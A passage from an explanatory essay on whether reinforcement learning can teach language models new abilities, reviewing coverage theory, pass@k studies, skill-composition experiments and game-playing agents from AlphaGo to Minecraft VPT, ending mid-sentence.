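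In their worst case, the base model needs at most six tries on average to produce the best answer, but training then makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers. A penalty tied to the original base model doesn't prevent this, but resetting the penalty's reference model does, at least in the simplified models they analyse. The failure depends on partial credit. With one problem and rewards of only 0 and 1, the average reward is the success rate, so the success rate can't fall while the average reward rises.

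### When one problem teaches another

The formula treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one problem can therefore raise p on another, even one the model has never solved.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a small Qwen model and a path-finding puzzle. The model received a list of connections describing a star with ten branches of ten nodes each. It had to write the path from the centre to a given tip, but never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve it, as did three methods meant to help with sparse reward, which gave credit for intermediate steps or encouraged varied answers.

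They then replaced half of the training problems with smaller stars of five branches with five nodes each. With the same algorithm, the model learned to solve the large stars. In a related run, a model trained only on the small stars solved about 65% of the large ones.

The choice of easier problem affected what the model learned. When the easy stars had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. When they had five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. Neither habit helped with the large stars.

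So a starting point only has to cover some problem from which the necessary skill can grow, not the final problem itself. This is encouraging both for people who want to push a language model past its current abilities and for people who want to do without one. But the result doesn't demonstrate learning from scratch, because this model could already read the puzzle and write out its reasoning.

### What the coverage theorems prove

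Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) answer the question in their title, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, for a simplified learner that adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features to maximise reward minus the KL penalty. The learner can obtain answers only by sampling them from the base model or an adjusted version of it. Foster and colleagues count separately how many answers the learner samples and how many it submits for a reward.

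The coverage coefficient measures the base model by the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y). This is roughly how many samples the learner must draw before it sees a high reward by chance. In the example with p = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.75/0.02, or about 38.

The main theorem shows that, in the worst case and with enough features, any algorithm of this kind must either submit at least an eighth of all possible answers for a reward, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling exponential in 1/β. The proof uses a problem with a single good answer that the learner must find. The learner can search for the weights that would make this answer likely, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or sample from the base model until the answer appears.

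The number of rewards need not grow in the same way. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that samples many answers but requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already tested. Good coverage therefore reduces the computation needed rather than the number of rewards, which matters if each reward requires a laboratory experiment.

Their answer is therefore yes, but the theorem is about coverage, so it would apply equally well to a base model that got its coverage from simulated play rather than text.

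*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies problems that each have exactly one correct answer, which is N tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of k tokens. If the base model gives that answer a probability α, the number of rewards needed to learn it grows like 1/α. This number can grow like k^N if the base model is no better than uniform guessing.

But if a checker confirms each token as the learner writes it, the worst case falls to about N × k guesses. For the four-token answer, that is 200,000 instead of 6 × 10¹⁸. Grading only the finished answer makes the number of guesses grow exponentially with the answer's length. Avoiding this requires a checker that can recognise a promising partial answer, and for a proof or a program, that checker may be nearly as hard to build as the solver.

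### Low loss is not the same as coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask whether next-token prediction produces coverage. They compare the model with the distribution its training text came from. The model fails on a response drawn from that distribution if it gives the response no more than 1/N of its true probability. Their coverage profile is the probability of such a failure, so lower is better. They prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when sampling about N answers and keeping the best.

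Their main theorem is that the model which best fits the training examples has a coverage profile that shrinks as the number of examples grows, and shrinks further for larger N. The bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the responses. This is encouraging, because small errors on every token could have compounded to make a good long answer very unlikely.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, that training finds the best fit, and that later prompts resemble the training prompts. To apply it to a task, Chen and colleagues also have to assume that good answers appear reasonably often in the text. That last assumption limits the theorem's relevance to the debate about AGI, because the theorem explains why pretraining helps a model find the sort of answer people write but guarantees nothing about answers they almost never write.

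A low prediction loss doesn't guarantee good coverage, because loss is an average and coverage depends on the worst failures. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a useful derivation. Model B gives the derivation its true probability, but model A gives it a billionth of that. This adds only 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or about 0.02, to A's average loss per document. If A's loss is 0.03 lower than B's on every other document, A has the lower loss overall, but it needs a billion times as many samples as B to produce the derivation.

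Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The models' predictions kept improving on average while their coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the best predictions was not the best one to sample from.

A model can also have a high loss despite good coverage. If an event is so rare that it never appears in the training data, the best-fitting model may give it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, although it covers everything except that one event. The omission matters only if the event is important, such as a discovery you want the model to make.

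The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is therefore not direct evidence that its base models have become better starting points, though they very likely have. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum coverage reinforcement learning requires. A model might reach the right answer through reasoning unlike any in its training text, and their measure would not count that success.

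### Early reward without human text

Researchers had several ways of getting a learner started before language models existed. All of them ask something of the environment.

A **curriculum** starts with problems the learner can sometimes solve and then makes them harder. The environment must offer many levels of difficulty, and the skills learned on easy levels must carry over to hard ones, unlike those learned on the two-branch stars. Partial credit can do the same within a single problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewarded a model for the share of tests its program passed, on tasks the model had never fully solved. After this warm-up, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test, but that was enough for the model to learn from all-or-nothing reward, and its pass@k eventually rose to nearly 100%. This method only works if a partly correct program can pass some of the tests.

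In **self-play**, the learner competes against copies of itself. A finished game of Go has a winner even if both players chose their moves at random, so each player starts with a success rate of about one half, which is close to ideal for learning, and keeps it as both improve. The environment has to be a contest with fixed rules and a clear winner, and each game has to take little enough compute to be repeated millions of times. There is no obvious equivalent for the accountant that Karpathy wanted to build.

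A **value function** predicts how well things will eventually turn out, and temporal-difference learning trains it by comparing successive predictions. If V is the prediction and r is any reward received on the way, the error signal is:

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Patel asked Sutton, who developed the method, how anyone could learn from a start-up that pays out once in ten years. Sutton answered that signs of progress raise the prediction, and this rewards the steps along the way. He explained the method with chess. If taking a piece raises the predicted chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.62, the 0.12 increase immediately reinforces the move.

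This handles long delays well, but it doesn't produce the first success. If V starts at zero everywhere and no reward arrives, every δ is zero too. One of the methods that failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's large stars had much the same problem. It estimated the value of each reasoning step by completing the answer several times from there, and since no completion succeeded, every estimate was zero. Value functions need situations that recur or resemble one another, and at least an occasional reward.

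Curiosity methods add a bonus for novelty, which gives the learner a reason to explore before it has received any other reward. Sutton told Patel that he, too, would include a reward for understanding the environment better. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that such methods have learned complex behaviour in games and robotics from scratch. These methods need an environment where exploring new situations tends to be useful, and text is a poor fit because almost any random string of tokens is new.

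Tuyls and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring novelty with a language model's internal representations. A response earned a larger bonus if its representation differed from those of the other responses in its group. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus found as many solutions to AIME 2024 problems in 80 tries as the same model did in 256 with ordinary GRPO training. The novelty measure relied on representations learned in pretraining, so the experiment supports adding curiosity to a language model more than replacing the model.

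The remaining option is to learn a **transition model**, which predicts what each action will do. An agent can learn one from every action it takes, even if it never earns a reward, and can then try out plans in the model instead of in the world. The environment has to respond to actions in regular ways and allow a lot of experimenting, and the agent needs some way to recognise a good outcome when its model predicts one. Planning still involves a wait of 1/p attempts, but a failed attempt in the model uses far fewer resources than one in the world.

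### Bits per episode

Transition models have another advantage, which is how much there is to learn from. If the only feedback is success or failure, the average information in one episode is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.02 it is 0.14 bits, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002. A rare success is very informative when it comes, but it hardly ever comes. A finer-grained reward can raise the limit, though probably not beyond a few useful bits.

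Predicting text has no such limit. When a learner sees the correct token, it gains information equal to its loss on that token, measured in bits. For a network that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens, this is 15.6 bits. The same network would gain about 0.0003 bits on average from guessing a token and being told only whether it was right.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information large models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. He estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 for most of the run. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a long software task, it might write a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement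 learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. A model may not absorb everything it sees, and many of the bits in web text, such as those encoding the exact wording of a hastily written comment, are worth very little. Whether a proof worked is only one bit, but it is information we want the model to learn from. Ord hypothesizes that because models learn so little per episode, they become very good at the tasks they practise but improve less elsewhere.

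Patel makes the same complaint about reward and infers that animals must be learning from something else. When he raised this with Sutton, Sutton agreed that reward is too small to teach everything but denied that an agent has to rely on it. "We learn from all the data," he said. In his design, the agent learns its transition model from all its sensations, and reward is a small but crucial part of what it predicts.

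The difference in scale is large even for an agent that works with text. Suppose a coding agent reads 2,000 tokens of error messages and test output during a task. If these tokens are about as predictable as Ord's pretraining text, they contain around 6,000 bits of information, while the final verdict contains at most one bit.

The information argument is therefore a good objection to learning from reward alone, which Sutton doesn't propose, but a weaker objection to learning without human text. An agent that predicts its own observations gets the same kind of dense signal as a model that predicts web pages. Text has the advantage that people have already collected it, and it describes far more of the world than one agent could visit. Experience includes the results of the agent's own actions, but the agent has to act to get it.

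An obvious compromise is to keep training a language model on everything it observes while it works, but researchers have told Patel that the simplest version of this does not work well.

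## Experiments that change the base model before reinforcement learning

If coverage matters as much as the theorems suggest, the same reward should have very different effects on different base models. This is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what text they were trained on. Several groups have instead pretrained small models themselves, or modified existing ones, and then compared how reinforcement learning changed each version.

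### Reward after 4 billion tokens

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how early in pretraining reinforcement learning becomes useful. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies (checkpoints) along the way, and then trained each checkpoint on maths problems until it stopped improving. In one arm, they applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, directly. In another, they followed the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written solutions, and then reinforcement learning on the same problems.

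Reinforcement learning already helped after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%.

That figure comes from a successful run. With a different random seed, the same checkpoint barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. The reward during training was nearly identical in the two runs, but on held-out problems the failed run's reward never exceeded 10%, the credit given for formatting the answer properly. By 10 billion tokens, this fragility was gone. From then on, direct reinforcement learning did about as well on GSM8K as the standard pipeline, although the model never saw a written solution to any of the training problems.

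Four billion tokens isn't a general threshold, because mathematics made up a fifth of the pretraining text, far more than in an ordinary collection of web pages. A model trained on more typical text would presumably have needed more tokens.

Imitation worked better with more solutions per problem. The comparison above used only one written solution for each problem, but the training set contains an average of 23. When Bansal and colleagues used them all, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. The varied demonstrations gave the model coverage that its own exploration didn't. But SFT lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks unrelated to maths by 4 to 8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

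### Maths text helped more than a larger model

Starting reinforcement learning early worked less well on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Direct reinforcement learning still improved the checkpoints, but it never matched the standard pipeline. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies.

The first remedy was a model four times as large, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the small model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its score didn't improve by more than the small model's did. The second remedy was to pretrain the small model again with 10 billion extra tokens of maths-heavy text. Reinforcement learning then produced much larger gains, and direct reinforcement learning matched SFT. Pretraining compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the extra text increased it by about 20%, compared with 300% for the larger model.

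More than a billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or programs, so the model had in effect been trained for the test. This fits the coverage theory well, but it is less encouraging about whether a good general base model will be a good starting point for tasks that nobody has written about.

A checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@k afterwards fairly well, and extra sampling did little to make up for a low starting pass@k. Bansal and colleagues collected problems that a model had solved at most 8 times in 64 tries, then trained it on them with either 5 or 64 answers per problem. Both runs performed about equally well in the end, but the run with 5 answers used less computation.

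### Raising and lowering the odds of one answer

Two checkpoints differ in many ways, so it's hard to be sure that coverage caused the difference in results. Clay and colleagues isolated coverage better in their film-quotation experiment. They fine-tuned each model once to make the line more likely and once to suppress it, then trained every version with the same reward.

Without fine-tuning, two of the smaller models produced the line more often after reinforcement learning, going from 0.48% to 10% of samples in one and from 0.31% to 0.7% in the other. When fine-tuning first raised these rates to 14% and 8%, reinforcement learning increased them to 98.7% and 92.5%. The suppressed versions never produced the line, before or after training.

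They repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. (The answer is 117.) This time they also tried a reward with partial credit, in which a second language model checked each attempt for five key steps of the known solution. The figures are success rates over 128 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Version of the model | Before RL | Reward for the final answer only | Reward with partial credit |
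|---|---|---|---|
| Answer made likelier | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row is impressive, but it doesn't quite support Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach a model behaviour that its base version almost never shows. The unmodified model's success rate of 3.9% implies a pass@128 of about 99%, so it could already find the answer, and partial credit helped training build on existing successes. The suppressed model is a harder test. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6 as it relearned some of the steps, but it never got to 117. The judge also had the solution to compare against, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

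The starting success rate doesn't fully explain the results either. With a similar starting rate and the same kind of all-or-nothing reward, Qwen2-7B had learned the quotation almost perfectly, while this model stalled on the maths problem.

The base model matters even when the reward contains no information. Clay and colleagues rewarded models with random numbers on a narrow set of 100 maths prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on maths benchmarks, because random reward reinforced what it already tended to do, which was correct maths. An OLMo 3 model, from a different family, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. Much of the research on this subject uses Qwen models, so a higher score after training isn't enough to show that a model learned from its reward.

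### Choosing everything the base model sees

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, went further and generated all the training data themselves. Their program wrote arithmetic word problems about places such as zoos and schools, and the number of operations in a problem set its difficulty. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses.

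In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128, whichever problems the researchers used for training. Beyond that range, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model wasn't trained on. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard for the model. Zhang and colleagues use the term "edge of competence" for the range of difficulty where these gains occur.

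A second experiment varied what the model knew about an unfamiliar setting. Pretraining covered the full range of difficulty in setting A, but only two-operation problems in setting B. When setting B made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to teach the model to solve problems in B. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. So the base model needed only the simplest pieces of the new setting, and reward could do the rest. (One percent sounds like a trace, but here it is around 100 million tokens.)

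They also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting tokens, but on data close to the problems used in reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the computation produced the best pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a large share was best for problems further outside it.

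### Does reward add abilities or select among them?

The result on familiar problems, a higher pass@1 with no change in pass@128, matches what Yue and colleagues reported from full-sized models in April 2025. They compared base models with their reward-trained counterparts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were well ahead on a single try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds.

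One run shows the pattern clearly. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to be right on a single try, but it could solve about 43 fewer of the problems given enough attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 given enough attempts, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a range of programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already produce,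 but doesn't give it fundamentally new ways to reason.

The small number of training problems may also have contributed to the narrowing in the table. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the 2,000 training problems but by only about 3 points on the test problems. Much of the later training seems to have taught the model those specific problems, and a larger set might have caused less narrowing.

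Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the pretrained prior, which they, like Han and colleagues, call a "double-edged sword". They argue that most outputs that depart from the base model's habits are nonsense and fail, so training discourages such departures. They also found that imitation can get past the limit. A Qwen model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model throughout the pass@k curve, so the network evidently had the capacity for more ability than reinforcement learning produced.

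### What a pass@k comparison can miss

Suppose a base model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row. Its success rate on that problem is probably below 0.3%, but it could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 in 2,000, the model would fail all 1,024 attempts about 60% of the time. A long training run might try the problem many more times, and so find and reinforce a correct answer that the test missed. Researchers would then report that training had expanded the range of problems the model could solve, when it had only made a rare answer common.

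Pass@256 can also understate what a model knows after reinforcement learning. The training makes a model's answers less varied, and a model that repeats itself gains little from extra tries, so its score can fall even if it has lost no knowledge. Yue and colleagues checked this by sampling more randomly from a trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its score rose a little but stayed below the base model's, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

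Many benchmarks also leave little room for reinforcement learning to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of the problems in one standard set within 256 tries, so any method would have looked like sharpening on that set.

Pass@k counts solved problems regardless of method. If a base model finds an answer by enumerating possibilities and the trained model finds it by a clever argument, both count equally toward pass@k. The difference matters for an AGI, because the argument might also work on the next problem.

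### Longer runs and wider search

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model solve problems its base model cannot. Researchers at NVIDIA, using a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), argued that long enough training lets a model solve some problems that its base model misses even with extensive sampling. According to Zhang and colleagues, ProRL's successes included synthetic reasoning tasks on which base models do badly, and their own results would predict that training expands a model's abilities on such tasks.

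NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains slowed after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or even began to fall. The company's next method, BroRL, instead increases the number of answers sampled for each problem. Other evidence that this helps is mixed. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, going from 8 answers to 32 slightly improved pass@k but didn't close the gap with the base model. Bansal and colleagues saw no lasting benefit from going from 5 to 64.

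Deliberate exploration is a more direct response. The novelty bonus that Tuyls and colleagues tested let a model find solutions in far fewer tries than ordinary GRPO training did. That comparison is with another trained model, so it doesn't show that the bonus would beat the base model at very large k. It does suggest that the algorithm causes some of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues found another sign of this when they added a small penalty for drifting from the base model. Pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 dropped sharply, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's variety.

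### Is imitation the culprit?

Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@32 during reinforcement learning to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that usually precedes it. In their standard pipeline, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while raising pass@1. When they skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the same checkpoint, both measures rose. They suspect that once a model has imitated solutions to a set of problems, it has little left to discover by practising those problems for reward.

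This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped SFT in their maths experiments, and their base models still overtook the RL-trained ones. Part of the disagreement may come from k, the number of tries per problem. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and a base model often needs more tries than that to catch up.

The starting models also differed greatly. An early checkpoint of a small model has plenty left to learn, whereas Qwen2.5 is a mature model from a company that cares about maths. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, cite earlier work which found that Qwen2.5 base models reason well even without a structured prompt, probably because of their pretraining data. If that data included many worked solutions, Qwen2.5 had already received something like SFT. Both results would then fit the view that training with reward adds most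 when a model hasn't yet seen how such problems are solved. Nobody outside the company can check how many worked solutions the data contained, because it isn't public.

### Combining known skills

Most new abilities are partly made up of existing ones. An original proof, for example, consists mostly of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. This raises the question of whether a model can learn from reward to combine skills it already has.

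Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. They started with a model that had learned functions for transforming strings of text, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task in which the model knew only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects, which makes this one of the clearer cases of a model learning something from reward that it didn't learn from imitation.

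Reinforcement learning apparently teaches a model to combine skills only if the rewarded problems require it to. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers rewarded maths skills one at a time. Models often scored above 69% on each skill but, in almost all cases, failed problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern, and adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

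*Composition-RL* (2026) describes how to create new problems with little effort by chaining two existing ones, so that the second needs the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, using expressions with unfamiliar structures. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed unreliable when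 the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)).

Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtained the most discouraging result. They invented a form of arithmetic that used 11 numbers with scrambled names, so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Each problem either gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, or gave the result and asked for the starting number. They used SFT to teach one copy of the model to reason forwards, one to reason backwards, and one to do either at random.

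All three copies scored about 80% on short problems. The researchers then rewarded them for solving longer ones. The copy that could use both methods learned to match the method to the problem, and its score rose above 95%. The other two never learned the method they lacked. On problems that didn't suit its method, the forwards-only copy went from 10.7% to 11.0%, and the backwards-only copy went from 11.9% to 11.6%.

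Reinforcement learning similarly failed to teach the model to combine skills unless the fine-tuning data included two-part problems, in which case it extended the ability to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, the model learned nothing from the longer problems, although it could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Krishnamurthy and colleagues' runs lasted at most 1,000 steps.

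### Shortcuts the base model never used

In another experiment, the first new methods appeared only after about 5,000 steps. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every move a model made. It has 20 symbols and a list of rewriting rules. For instance, if b can expand to dff, then dff can contract to b. They pretrained a small network from random weights on long chains of randomly chosen expansions and contractions. They then gave the network a string and rewarded it for contracting that string to the single symbol the string had come from.

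The network had only 256 tokens to do this, and solving the harder strings took more steps than would fit, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts that were absent from pretraining. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae can go to a in a single move.

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 16 problems per level in 1,024 tries at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries. Its early successes used only the basic rules. It then began using valid shortcuts more often, and by about step 12,500 it used them more than the basic moves. It kept finding new shortcuts and reusing old ones.

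Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO, because imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes, so it removed most of the bad shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data. In some versions, contractions tended to come one after another, and in others they were scattered among expansions. Networks pretrained on the scattered versions never reliably developed shortcuts, even when the total number of contractions matched that of a version that worked. The base model had to know the rules and to have seen them used in sequence, although the pretraining data never showed them being used to reach a goal.

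A repeat of the main experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of increasing difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 tries, while the version it started from rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. The trained model also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits where it could be used.

This is the most convincing case of expansion among these studies, because the researchers could see what was new. However, every shortcut the network found is a sequence of moves it already knew, and it invented no new rules. Sutton and Javed want agents that form abstractions nobody gave them, and a reusable shortcut is a modest example of one. Nobody knows whether the same process could produce a new scientific concept.

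The experiment also separates the value of pretraining from the value of human text, which the wider debate tends to conflate. The small network depended heavily on pretraining, but its pretraining data contained no human writing or demonstrations of the task. A program generated that data by using the rules at random. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' models, whose word problems came from a generator. A useful starting point doesn't have to come from human text if somebody can write a program that generates the right experience. Javed's objection to synthetic data applies here, because the person writing that program must already know the rules.

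### Bringing reward into pretraining

If reward is useful so early, there is less reason to keep the two stages separate. Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from SFT and reinforcement learning at every step. This gave the best pass@32 among their methods that used one written solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either method alone. It did not reduce performance outside maths.

Other researchers have changed the pretraining task itself. Bansal and colleagues describe methods, including Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP, in which the model writes out reasoning before predicting the next token. In another approach, the model reasons about the next sentence and earns a reward based on how its answer compares with the real text.

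One way to score such reasoning is by how much it improves the prediction. If the correct token had a probability of 0.1 without the reasoning and 0.4 with it, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, and the difference of about 1.4 can be the reward. Every passage supplies its own correct tokens, so reward is no longer sparse.

These methods address one of Han and colleagues' complaints, that most text records conclusions without the thinking behind them. They do much less to address Sutton's objection, because the model is still rewarded for predicting what people wrote. The model also has to write some helpful reasoning before reinforcement learning can strengthen it, so some ordinary pretraining presumably has to come first.

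It is unclear how much pretraining matters, because none of these studies reports what happens when reinforcement learning begins from random weights. The earliest checkpoint for which Bansal and colleagues report a success had been trained on 4 billion tokens. The largest model pretrained for any of these experiments had 4 billion parameters, and Bansal and colleagues say that frontier scale remains to be tested. Almost all the tasks were mathematics, programming or puzzles with an automatic check, in which an attempt ends once the model answers.

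## Agents trained without human data, in games and simulated worlds

Agents that start from random weights have had their greatest successes in games. Both sides of the debate cite DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo and its successors.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo was trained in the same two stages as a modern language model. Its network first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved through self-play. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations, using its networks to decide which ones to explore and to estimate who was ahead. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

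AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting from random weights and the rules. For every move, it ran a search guided by its network, and training then adjusted the network to predict the search's preferred move and the eventual winner. Search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone, so the network could improve by imitating the program's own search.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It had played about five million games against itself, according to a summary of Silver's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

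DeepMind redesigned the network and the search at the same time as it removed the human data, so the 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of removing the data. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, is a better comparison. It used much the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-built features of the board. In a graph from DeepMind (2017), the version that beat Lee has an Elo rating of about 3,500 and Master has one of about 4,750. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so Master would have won more than 99.9% of games against the older program. Better methods could therefore have produced a score close to 100–0 without giving up the human data.

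A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days and beat Master by 89 games to 11, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Some of that lead may come from dropping human games and some from dropping hand-built features. Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero, the next program in the series, was an improvement because it used experience instead of human knowledge. The win over Master fits Sutton's view, but it also fits Patel's view that human data simply stops helping at scale.

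In a more controlled comparison, Silver and his colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network overtook it at Go within 24 hours. Sutton would expect this result, though the human-trained network had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the experiment shows the limits of imitation alone and provides little evidence about imitation as a first stage.

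### What the later programs did without

AlphaZero dropped the parts of the method that were specific to Go, and also learned chess and shogi from their rules. Sutton, who plays chess, was impressed that it would sacrifice pieces for a better position and wait a long time for the benefit, a style of play nobody had shown it.

MuZero no longer needed the rules for its search, because it used a learned transition model that predicted rewards, good moves and likely outcomes. It still got the legal moves and the winner from the real game. MuZero also learned Atari games, whose rules are hard to write down in a form that a search can use.

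The best evidence that human data helps comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019. DeepMind first trained it to imitate recorded human games, then penalized it for straying too far from human play. In a test without the human data, the program was much weaker.

This casts some doubt on the idea that self-play solves the problem of sparse reward, since evenly matched beginners each win about half their games in StarCraft, just as they do in Go. A likely explanation is that beginners can learn only from strategies they happen to try. If neither player ever builds a certain kind of army, neither learns to use it or defend against it, however often they win.

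A game's complexity alone doesn't make training on human games necessary, though. In the same year, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complicated team game, beat the world champions after learning by self-play from random weights. Its designers did give it some guidance by rewarding intermediate achievements such as collecting gold.

### Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard

Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and craft tools from them, with no opponent and no fixed end. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then find a diamond deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

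In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tried to teach an OpenAI agent to go one step further and craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agent saw the screen and controlled the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, like a human player. Even when already facing a tree, it had to attack 60 times in a row to collect a single log. If a random policy attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is almost as low as the chance of the random four-token guess succeeding.

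There was plenty of Minecraft video online, but it didn't record which keys people had pressed. The researchers solved this in four steps:

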